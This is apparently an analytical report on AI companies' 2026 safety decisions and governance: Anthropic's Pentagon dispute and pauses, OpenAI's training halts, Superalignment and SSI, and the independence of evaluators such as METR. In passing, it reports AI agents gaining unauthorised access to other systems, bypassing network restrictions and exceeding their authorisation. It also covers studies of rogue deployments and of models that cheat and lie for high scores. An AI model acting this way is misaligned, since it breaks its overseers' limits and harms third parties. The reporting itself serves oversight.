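In the same week, Anthropic was arguing with the US Department of Defense over a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic didn't allow the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with defence contractors. Anthropic went to court in March.

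The contract was worth little more than 1% of what Anthropic took in during the first half of the year. The designation was a much greater threat. Anthropic's executives told the court it could cost the company billions of dollars of revenue in 2026. Growth elsewhere seems to have more than made up for any losses, but Amodei couldn't have known in February that it would.

Formally, this decision belonged to management, because the trustees elect directors and have no say over customer contracts. Investors could not have forced Anthropic to accept the terms, since they elected only one director.

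Of Anthropic's decisions in 2026, the refusal is perhaps the best evidence that its leaders will risk a lot of money for a principle, although the principle concerned how a customer used the model, not whether the model was safe to release. No accident had forced the decision, and signing would have been easier. The best rival explanation is that refusing helped recruitment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. People who might work for Anthropic or buy from it may well have admired the refusal, but being blacklisted by one's own government is a very risky way to recruit.

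OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. It said the agreement respected similar limits, but it accepted the use of its models for all lawful purposes. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to disclose whether its Safety and Security Committee, which can block unsafe releases, reviewed the contract. The two companies responded differently to the Pentagon, although both have structures meant to protect a mission.

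### Claude Mythos Preview and the summer halt

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their own systems first, rather than putting the model on general sale. These organisations included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom, which all supply Anthropic with computing or chips.

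The Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't explain this decision. Williams and Freund point out that version 3.0 had removed its references to cyber operations, which older versions had only kept under assessment. Since 2 April, the policy had included a sentence confirming that Anthropic remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate. The company had stopped promising to take such steps six weeks before, so it gave up sales of its best model on its own judgement.

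Anthropic may have given up less revenue than it seems. A very large model takes a lot of computing to run, and Anthropic was already short of capacity, so each sale of Mythos Preview might have displaced sales of another model. That doesn't make the safety reason false, but it would mean Anthropic could act on it without losing much revenue.

In the summer Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during badly configured security tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. It lost research time, but customers could still buy Claude. Almost any company would stop a test that was breaking into other people's computers, if only for legal reasons, so the halt is very weak evidence that the trust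 or the company's public purpose influenced the decision.

### OpenAI's pauses

In August, OpenAI paused some training and evaluation after a more serious incident of the same kind, the break-in at Hugging Face. It was also preparing a new model, GPT-6 Astra, and had preliminarily found that Astra might have reached the "critical" level in cyber operations, the highest in its safety framework. OpenAI announced further safeguards on 18 August and restarted its largest training run on 28 August. It released Astra to a limited group of users in early September, so the pause delayed the company by a few weeks.

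OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a published set of voluntary safety commitments that it had last updated in April 2025, calls for the company to stop further development once a model reaches the critical level. OpenAI was also supposed to revise the framework before any model reached that level, but Not For Private Gain found in September that the company had not yet set out which safeguards a critical model needs. OpenAI had restarted the training run anyway. The critics describe the protections for Astra as improvised.

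They also worry about the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May to comply with Californian and European rules. It omits the duty to stop at the critical level and mostly covers models that OpenAI releases to outsiders. OpenAI can face penalties in California for breaking this narrower framework, while its stricter promise is still voluntary. Williams and Freund had warned in March that other developers might weaken their commitments after Anthropic did. The new framework is consistent with that warning, but a company complying with a new law would probably write something similar anyway.

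The September pause was broader. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, an agent in a training run got around network restrictions on 20 September. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would also pause other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed government websites.

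OpenAI set no end date for the September pause and said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards. That made the pause potentially much more expensive, because every extra week gives rivals time to catch up while OpenAI keeps paying for its computers. But OpenAI had strong reasons to act regardless of its charter, because the pause followed its second serious failure in three months and California's attorney general was already investigating the first.

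On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. The next day, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

Safety and profit probably didn't conflict much here, though the decision looks expensive because a company about to ask for $30 billion would normally like to have a new product to show. People buy AI agents to do what they are told, so a model that exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. OpenAI still had a leading model to sell, since GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old. Investors may also have feared another break-in more than a late upgrade.

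OpenAI has linked its stock market listing to safety as well. IBTimes Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* reports that in September Altman called a listing in 2026 "ill-advised" given the concerns about AI safety. But OpenAI had reportedly been considering a delay since June to get a higher valuation, and in August its finance chief talked to staff about a listing in 2027. Safety concerns were therefore at most an additional reason for a delay that OpenAI already wanted on financial grounds.

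The Safety and Security Committee had the power to order each of OpenAI's pauses. The best evidence that it uses this power is still the testimony its chair, Zico Kolter, gave in May, before any of the pauses. Not For Private Gain describes the August pause as the company's own action. Not For Private Gain also asked OpenAI to say when the committee had delayed or stopped a release in its first annual report on its mission, due around the end of October.

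Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board on 9 September, between the two pauses, and the second pause was stricter. A committee with more technical knowledge might well have demanded more, but another failure so soon after the first would have had much the same effect, so the timing alone is weak evidence that his arrival made the difference.

### Whether the industry should slow down together

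On 12 September, Dario Amodei publicly argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the rate at which they make models more capable (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors (recursive self-improvement) and that the Hugging Face incident had shown what a large group of badly behaved agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group might be able to take over the entire internet.

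He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He thought there was now plenty to study, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work in-house with employee-like access, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek a wider agreement that included China. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second might need government help, because competition law can forbid rivals from agreeing to slow down.

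He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This is a sensible way to design an agreement, since companies are more likely to sign one that doesn't put them behind their rivals. But Anthropic would keep its place if everyone slowed down equally, so supporting such an agreement doesn't test whether it would accept a loss.

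Altman agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would admit outside evaluators too. The next day he added that developers need not "wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" before starting work, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Taken literally, his statements asked more of individual companies than Amodei's had. Within two weeks OpenAI stopped much of its own training, but it did so after an incident, so nobody can tell whether the promise made any difference.

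Elon Musk, whose company rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic, wrote that Amodei was right. But on 15 September Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

Zuckerberg's example is a problem for Amodei's argument. If competition makes it too damaging for one company to wait, Meta shouldn't have waited. Amodei could answer that a short delay to one product does a company much less harm than months of slower research, and that Meta had less of a lead to lose. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, regards the frontier as a contest between Anthropic and OpenAI. Zuckerberg may also be thinking of faulty models, which a company can fix by itself, while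 Amodei is thinking of the use of AI to build better AI, which one company can't stop everyone else from doing.

Other critics focused on who was making the proposal. Alberto notes that some people read the essay as marketing before the listing, while others thought it didn't go nearly far enough. Karpf (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He thinks Anthropic's chief executive is disqualified from setting the pace, however sincere he may be, because the company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

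A leader can benefit from an agreed speed limit because the limit makes it harder to overtake. But the leader also gives up the chance to pull further ahead, which could be worth a great deal to a company growing as fast as Anthropic. So self-interest alone doesn't clearly predict whether Anthropic would support a limit. Karpf's point about who should decide holds either way, and Amodei himself wanted governments to require outside evaluators at every frontier developer. Trump refused to support a slowdown.

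### What Anthropic told investors and what it did next

Six weeks after the essay, Anthropic had to explain its plans to potential shareholders. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept the outside evaluators but won't otherwise slow down on its own, because it thinks the other measures work only if the whole industry takes part. He also finds that the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

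Amodei sounded quite different on the day of the listing, 19 November, when he said Anthropic would pace the training and release of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe and under human control. The Hindustan Times also quotes him as saying, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." He made no exception for what rivals might do.

The two positions are compatible, because a company can refuse to slow the whole field by itself and still refuse to release a model it considers unsafe. But they would lead to different decisions if Anthropic had doubts about a model and a less careful rival was about to release something similar. Under the listing-day statement, Anthropic would wait, while the argument behind the new Responsible Scaling Policy would give it a reason to go ahead. The prospectus is probably worded more carefully than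 the statement, because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus but nobody could easily hold Amodei to the statement in court.

Eleven days later, on 30 November, Anthropic did slow down alone, announcing that it had paused the general release of new frontier models (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It had also moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company was moving more than 100 extra employees to safety and security work, and that Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

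Because there was no incident, this is better evidence than any of the pauses in August and September. Amodei called the delays costly, and we can roughly estimate the cost. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's growth in the third quarter at about 45%, and at that rate revenue grows by about 19% in six weeks. If the delay set all of that growth back by six weeks, revenue would be about 16% lower than without the delay, or $2.7 billion a quarter at the third quarter's level. This estimate is probably too high, because much of the growth comes from models Anthropic already sells. It is also only about 1% of the $249 billion the company had after the listing.

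The greater risk is to Anthropic's position. Amodei notes that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so six weeks could be a large part of a lead.

There were also commercial reasons for the delay. Anthropic is using the time to build better-protected computer systems for its most sensitive models. Those models are also its most valuable property, so it would want to protect them from theft even if they were harmless. It can use any spare computing capacity for customers it couldn't otherwise serve. Acting first also lent some credibility to the law Amodei proposed the same day, which would limit Anthropic's rivals too.

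Investors didn't seem to mind. Michael Parekh, citing Reuters in his newsletter, writes that the shares had dipped below the $83 offer price the week before but rose about 8%, to $98.85, in early trading on the news, adding nearly $100 billion to the company's value. One morning's trading may reflect many other things, but it doesn't support the idea that shareholders punish every delay.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model for AI research. Parekh notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic has volunteered for between a sixth and a quarter of the wait it thinks everyone should accept. The 14-day wait fits Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus better than it fits the promise to take as long as necessary, while the opposite is true of the six-week delay.

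Amodei claims in his second essay that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that this is sometimes true, but says that at other times the company fails to do the right thing or circumstances force its decision. This seems a fair description of Anthropic's 2026. OpenAI was still preparing for its own listing.

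### Which decisions the documents explain

The governance documents mainly help explain why nobody stopped these decisions. Anthropic's investors couldn't force it to accept the Pentagon's terms or, after the listing, to start training in November. OpenAI's shareholders couldn't dismiss its board over the September pause. At a company under ordinary shareholder control, a chief executive who stopped work on the best products without setting a date to resume might soon have lost the job.

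Funding and corporate structure explain less about why the leaders wanted to be cautious. No document required Anthropic to turn down the Pentagon, hold back Mythos Preview or delay its next model. Anyone trying to predict those decisions would have learned more from Amodei's essays than from the charter or the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's August pause is an exception, because its safety framework already specified what to do about a model with critical capabilities. The two delays that Kolter described are also exceptions, if his account is right, because the committee's members have no duty to investors.

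Meta delayed Muse over safety even though it has no trust, controlling charity or public benefit charter. Like Anthropic, it has founder control, since Zuckerberg holds most of the votes and can ignore other shareholders. Founder control protects whatever the founders want, including both the February rewrite and the November delay.

A tougher test would be a case where a board or trust blocked a profitable model that the chief executive wanted to release. None of the 2026 decisions was clearly such a case. Kolter's example comes closest, but he said the company hadn't objected.

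## Superalignment and Safe Superintelligence: two safety teams with large budgets

A developer decides how much money and compute its safety researchers get long before it decides whether to release a model. Ilya Sutskever has led teams under two very different arrangements. As chief scientist at OpenAI, he co-led Superalignment, a team that shared chips with the people building products. In June 2024 he co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which has no products. Both worked towards controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and both started with resources that few safety researchers have had.

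### A fifth of OpenAI's compute

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced the team in July and gave it four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, or making it follow human intentions. Developers relied on people to judge a model's answers, but people can't reliably judge a system much smarter than themselves. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, test it thoroughly, and then scale up its research with vast amounts of compute.

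OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the compute it had "secured to date", spread over the four years. That amount was fixed, so its share of OpenAI's compute would shrink as the company used more. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, used 50 in the following year, and doubled its use every year after that. The promised 20 units would come to five a year, which is a tenth of OpenAI's compute in the first year and little more than 1% in the fourth.

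The promise was also vague. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that, according to one person familiar with the team, nobody had explained whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth. OpenAI had promised the compute for solving the problem, not for this one team, and expected other teams to contribute, so it could arguably have counted the compute they used as well.

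Still, OpenAI seems to have fallen well short of its pledge. Six sources told Kahn that the team never got close to 20% of the compute secured by July 2023. It received an ordinary budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter, and executives routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between reviews. Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation from April 2026, puts the team's share at around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. Such a small share could fit the pledge only if most of the compute was due in the fourth year, and OpenAI closed the team before the end of the first.

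The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment. Some sources feared losing their shares, because OpenAI's exit agreements had a clause allowing it to take back vested equity from former employees who criticised it. Altman said he hadn't known about the clause, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing it. The clause gave former employees a financial reason to keep quiet about safety.

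Why the executives refused is less clear. Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after the November 2023 board crisis, in which Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments about chips. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. Chips were scarce across the industry, so other research teams may often have been refused too. But the team's compute depended on the goodwill of executives who also had products to launch, and nobody had the right to enforce a promise made in a blog post.

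### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

The team's best-known paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov, Kirchner and colleagues, December 2023), studied how people might supervise a model that knows more than they do. No such model existed, so the researchers used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a much larger one in place of the superintelligence.

They first trained the small model on correct answers to a task. It then labelled new examples, making plenty of mistakes, and they trained the large model on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision. They measured success by the share of the gap that the large model closed despite its bad labels:

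performance gap recovered = (large model with weak labels − small model) / (large model with correct labels − small model)

For example, if the small model gets 60% of answers right, and the large model gets 90% right when trained on correct labels and 75% when trained on the small model's labels, the large model has recovered half the gap. If it copied all of the small model's mistakes, it would recover none of the gap.

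The experiments used models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task: language classification, chess puzzles, and predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its labels came from a model roughly as capable as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Changing the training so that GPT-4 gave more weight to its own confident answers when they conflicted with the labels raised the figure to nearly 80%. A large model has already learned a lot from its training text, so even bad labels can be enough to show it which task to do.

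On the chatbot answers, the simple method recovered only about 10%, its weakest result. This task most resembles frontier practice, because developers use predictions of this kind to train their assistants.

The paper acknowledges two further problems. GPT-4 was trained on a lot of human writing, which probably included people doing similar tasks, whereas nobody has written down answers to problems beyond human ability. A superhuman model might also be very good at predicting human errors, and so learn to repeat them. The small model only supplied labels, and the large model wasn't tested while trying to deceive it, so Kahn is too generous in describing the experiment as getting a less powerful model to control a more powerful one.

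This is nevertheless a good example of what a safety team can do inside a frontier developer. Outsiders couldn't have run the same experiment because they had no access to GPT-4 as it was before OpenAI turned it into an assistant. They could follow it up on smaller models, though, using code that OpenAI published. OpenAI and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt also offered $10 million in grants for outside research on superintelligence alignment.

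Interest in weak-to-strong generalisation continued after the Superalignment team ended. When Jan Leike, the team's other leader, joined Anthropic in May 2024, he said his new team would work on it, along with automated alignment research. A second frontier developer therefore considered the question worth funding. Most safety papers don't achieve that, but it doesn't show that either company has used the method to train a model for release.

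### Leike resigns and OpenAI closes the team

Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned within days. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities. In posts that Kahn quotes, he said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved the roughly 25 remaining members to other parts of the company. At least six other safety researchers had left OpenAI in the preceding months.

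Altman and Greg Brockman thanked Leike and agreed that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work. They wanted to emphasise testing the models OpenAI was building much more than theories about how to make future ones safe. Testing may be a sensible way to make current products safer, but a company with products would have to do it anyway, whereas Superalignment had been studying a problem that customers did not have yet.

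There is a reasonable case for the reorganisation. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, reports that OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its wider research arm instead of keeping them separate. Safety researchers who work alongside the people training a model may hear about problems sooner and find it easier to get them fixed, while a separate team can write excellent papers that its colleagues never read. But people can check a separate team's budget against what the company promised. Once the team's members were spread across the research arm, even OpenAI would have had trouble saying how much compute superintelligence alignment was getting.

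John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who took over its alignment work from Leike, left for Anthropic in August 2024. In October 2024 OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI, and in February 2026 it disbanded its Mission Alignment team. Tech Brew says that OpenAI has now closed most of its safety teams. A company representative reportedly replied "That's not, like, a thing" when the New Yorker asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety.

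A count of closed teams probably exaggerates the decline, because OpenAI still employs safety researchers and stopped training its most capable models in September 2026. But the problem Superalignment was meant to solve in four years, by July 2027, remains. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them, and that no available fix is reliable yet. He sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, so he is well placed to know what the company has tried.

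### A company with nothing to sell

Sutskever started SSI a month after leaving OpenAI, with Daniel Gross, an investor who had led AI projects at Apple, and Daniel Levy, another former OpenAI researcher. They planned to build a safe superintelligence and to sell nothing until they had. Fortune (2024) quotes their promise of "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles". They also said their business model would insulate safety from short-term commercial pressure.

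At SSI, researchers don't compete with a product team for chips, and no customers are waiting for the next version. This would understandably appeal to someone who had worked on Superalignment.

In the hypothetical example of a delay costing $5 billion, a company had to put a weight of 0.47 on strangers' losses to justify waiting. SSI has no sales to lose, so waiting might cost it less. As a rough comparison, if it were spending $2 billion a year, a six-month delay would cost it $1 billion, and a weight of about 0.05 would be enough.

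However, SSI plans only one product, so unlike Anthropic it would have no older models to sell during a delay. Having no product yet removes the pressure of quarterly sales but makes the first release extremely important. If a delay let a rival reach superintelligence first and cut SSI's value by $20 billion, its leaders would have to weigh strangers' losses about twice as heavily as the company's own to accept the delay.

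Investors were happy to pay for this plan.

| Date | Amount raised | Reported valuation | Named investors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion | Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital, DST Global, SV Angel |
| Spring 2025 | $2 billion | $30–32 billion | Greenoaks (lead investor) |
| July 2026 | Reportedly $5 billion | Not disclosed | Nvidia |

The first two valuations come from *Safe Superintelligence Inc*, an encyclopaedia article, which also says SSI had only about 20 employees in March 2025. A report from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), gives a higher figure for the second round, $32 billion. For the total, Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites The Economist's figure of $8 billion, while SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia’s Vera Rubin platform*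 (2026) says more than $7 billion.

If those valuations include the new money, the first investors paid $1 billion for a fifth of SSI, and by the spring of 2025 their stake was worth about $6 billion on paper, before SSI had published any results. Such gains ease the pressure on SSI for a while, because its investors can do well without a product. But the gains depend on new investors buying at higher and higher prices. An investor who bought in at the $32 billion valuation and wants to triple the money needs SSI to be worth $96 billion, or more if it issues further shares.

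Some investors may already be impatient. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reports an unattributed estimate that several have been pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a launch. In August 2026 Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides owns part of SSI, said publicly that the company would release its first model that month. It's odd for an investor to announce a release date for a company without product cycles, although Baker may have been passing on news rather than applying pressure.

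In 2025 SSI reportedly turned down Meta's offer to buy the company. Gross, then chief executive, soon left for Meta's new superintelligence laboratory, and Sutskever took over. Selling would have given the investors a quick profit, so the refusal is decent evidence that they don't run SSI. It also suggests that much depends on Sutskever. OpenAI and Anthropic have published at least some rules about who can overrule their leaders, but SSI hasn't said how its votes are divided.

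### From Google's chips to Nvidia's

Even if SSI doesn't need customers, it needs chips. It began using Google's TPUs, AI chips that Google designs itself, under a partnership announced in April 2025. They were its main source of compute until the summer of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*, citing the Wall Street Journal. Google's parent company also owns shares in SSI, so a shareholder was supplying SSI's chips while building models that SSI's superintelligence would have to compete with.

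On 27 July 2026, SSI and Nvidia announced a long-term partnership. Nvidia would invest in SSI, and SSI would get access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest computing platform. According to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026), SSI expects the partnership to increase its compute tenfold within 12 months.

The widely reported figure of $5 billion for NVIDIA's investment isn't official. NVIDIA (2026) announced only a "substantial investment", and Verdict's *Nvidia to invest billions in Ilya Sutskever’s AI venture* attributes the figure to Bloomberg. Several other outlets repeat it, but they may all depend on the same few reports, so the repetition adds little certainty.

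Nvidia did see SSI's unpublished research. It says it joined the partnership "after obtaining rare access", which sounds like an investor checking what it was about to buy. The headline of Evertiq's *Nvidia to invest $5B in startup, accesses its ‘closely guarded research’* (2026) might suggest that the investment bought this access, but the announcement doesn't mention any right to continued access. The two companies will, however, work together on Nvidia's current and future platforms, drawing on SSI's ideas about where AI is heading. That gives Nvidia a commercial use for at least some of what SSI knows.

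Nvidia can be a patient investor because it can profit before SSI launches anything, provided that SSI keeps buying its processors. Globes expects SSI to pay back the investment through these purchases, which would be another case of circular financing. According to The Decoder, the deal also helps Nvidia defend its chip business against Google, a rival supplier.

Those computers could mean that SSI has to raise money again sooner. Suppose, with invented figures, that SSI spent $100 million a year on staff and $200 million on compute. Its first $3 billion would have lasted ten years. With ten times the compute at the same unit price, it would spend $2.1 billion a year, and even $8 billion would last less than four years. Newer chips should do more work per dollar, so the actual increase in spending may be smaller. But by choosing to grow, SSI has given up some of the protection from investors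 that it had when it was small.

SSI probably benefits from having two rival suppliers among its shareholders, because neither can easily dictate terms while the other wants SSI's business. The protection is incomplete because SSI has to rewrite software each time it switches suppliers.

### Research that nobody can read

SSI has published almost nothing. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, found no model, product, paper or public demonstration from SSI as of 14 November 2026, 29 months after its founding. The model Baker had promised for August hadn't appeared. FutureSearch gave SSI an 8% chance of publicly releasing or announcing anything in 2026, and a 42% chance of still having released nothing by the end of 2028.

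Other developers therefore have no work from SSI to cite, test or build into their training. SSI may have influenced them privately, for example through people who changed jobs, but there is no public evidence of this. Other well-funded start-ups have released work. According to Singh, The Economist counted 29 research-focused AI companies founded in the past two years. Fewer than 35% had a commercial product, but slightly more than half had published code.

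Sutskever has given some reasons for patience. In a November 2025 interview, which 机器之心 summarises, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when developers improved their models mainly by adding data and compute. He thinks scaling now brings smaller leaps and that AI is returning to an age of research. In his view, one of the most basic problems is that models generalise much worse than people do, so they cope badly with situations unlike their training. If he is right, a few dozen people with time to think might find something that a company with monthly releases would miss. A fixed publication schedule could also push such a team towards small, safe results.

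If SSI finds a way to make AI learn much more like a human, publishing it would help every developer, including careless ones, so keeping it secret could be responsible as well as profitable. FutureSearch notes that Sutskever has left open the possibility of publishing work on the safety of superintelligence while keeping SSI's main research private.

Publishing safety research while keeping capabilities research private would be a good compromise if SSI could separate the two. But its founders treat safety and capability as one technical problem, so a paper explaining why their system is safe might also explain how to build it. So far, SSI hasn't published either kind of research.

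Waiting to publish is risky because alignment researchers can miss their own mistakes. Anyone can read the weak-to-strong paper and see that the method did badly on chatbot preferences. If SSI had a similar result, only about 50 employees and a few investors might know. Sutskever's impressive record is a fair reason to fund him, but a frontier developer can't use it to judge whether a particular method works.

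Nvidia's interest is some evidence of the research's value, since its engineers have seen part of the work and presumably understood it. But as FutureSearch points out, Nvidia is an investor and commercial partner, so its praise isn't an independent assessment.

The Nvidia deal weakens one argument for secrecy, though, because SSI evidently can show its work to outsiders without publishing it. It could let a few independent alignment researchers read its safety arguments in confidence and say publicly whether they found the arguments convincing.

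## Safety evaluators paid by donors, clients and governments

For about 11 weeks from mid-August 2026, researchers from METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier models, studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. They wrote a report of about 100 pages, and the public version came out on 5 November. According to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the researchers had found most informative.

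Donors pay METR's researchers, but only a developer can give them access to its models. Anthropic didn't pay for this work, so fees can't explain the redactions. Other evaluators charge the developers they test, and British taxpayers fund an institute that does similar work.

### What finance learned about paid inspectors

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold bundles of mortgages paid credit-rating agencies to grade them. A bank that disliked a grade could take its next bundle to another agency. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded in 2011 that the three largest agencies had helped cause the crisis, because investors had relied on grades that were far too generous.

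The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 in a scandal that involved its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which had also earned large consulting fees from Enron. In 2002 Congress banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. It also required a committee of independent directors, rather than managers, to choose the auditor, though the company still pays the auditor's fees.

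The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, gets most of its funding from fees those banks pay, but a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. An inspector can therefore be paid by the company it inspects and still be hard for that company to pressure, as long as someone else does the hiring and firing.

An evaluator that refuses developers' fees still has a reason to avoid harsh reports, because it depends on developers for access. Suppose an evaluator tests five developers a year and charges each $4 million, and a harsh report raises from 10% to 40% the chance that a developer won't invite it back. The report then reduces the evaluator's expected fees by $1.2 million a year and makes it more likely to lose a fifth of its evidence. A donor-funded evaluator would lose no fees, but it would be just as likely to lose the evidence. It could also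 lose some donations if its donors give because of its access to developers.

### METR's donors and its free tokens

METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding scheme housed at the conference organisation TED. Other supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and Britain's AI Security Institute. METR also earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. These sources are fairly varied for a field in which many nonprofits depend on a few donors.

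METR once accepted gifts from developers' employees, provided that the donors weren't senior decision-makers and that such gifts made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses any donation that an employee of a frontier developer makes or directs, according to METR's *Why donate?*. The stricter rule has probably cost METR more in lost donations since Anthropic's listing, because few people are both as rich and as interested in AI safety as Anthropic's staff. As worded, the rule applies to employees, so a former employee with a fortune in shares could apparently still give.

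METR accepts free tokens, the units of text that developers charge for when customers use a model. It describes the amount as significant and uses them for evaluations, research and engineering. If a developer stopped supplying them, METR could ask donors to pay for access to publicly available models, but donations could not buy access to unreleased ones.

METR also competes with developers for staff. It has to judge safety arguments that depend on details of how a developer trained its model, so it needs people who could do that training themselves. METR's *Careers* page says its base salaries are competitive with those at top AI labs, but a nonprofit can't offer shares. Whenever developers raise pay, METR has to ask its donors for more. Its researchers may also want to work for a developer one day, which gives them a personal reason to stay on good terms with developers.

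### What METR may publish

METR's terms with developers varied a good deal during 2026. It got the best terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models. METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but couldn't make it very hard to shut down.

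None of the four companies had the right to approve the report, but each could withdraw without public disclosure until it approved the use of its non-public information. If a fifth company had withdrawn because its safeguards looked worst, readers would have seen only the other four and got a more reassuring picture. Companies could also redact non-public information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

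METR says its need for good relationships with developers affected both the silent exit and how hard it resisted redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to the assessment, as most careful researchers would. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, which is a greater loss because a regulator or prospective employee would want to know which developer has the weakest safeguards.

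In June 2026, a month after that report, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on worse terms. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of the post that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve it.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and took no payment. OpenAI showed them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of what its agents had done. It could redact anything non-public from their report except the general scope and terms of the engagement, and its comments also led to changes in emphasis and tone. The investigators said that, apart from the redactions they had marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

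They didn't examine the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own investigation. So however good their report was on the agents' behaviour, it couldn't establish whether OpenAI had neglected early warnings. That is the question most relevant to OpenAI's legal duty to put safety before shareholders' interests.

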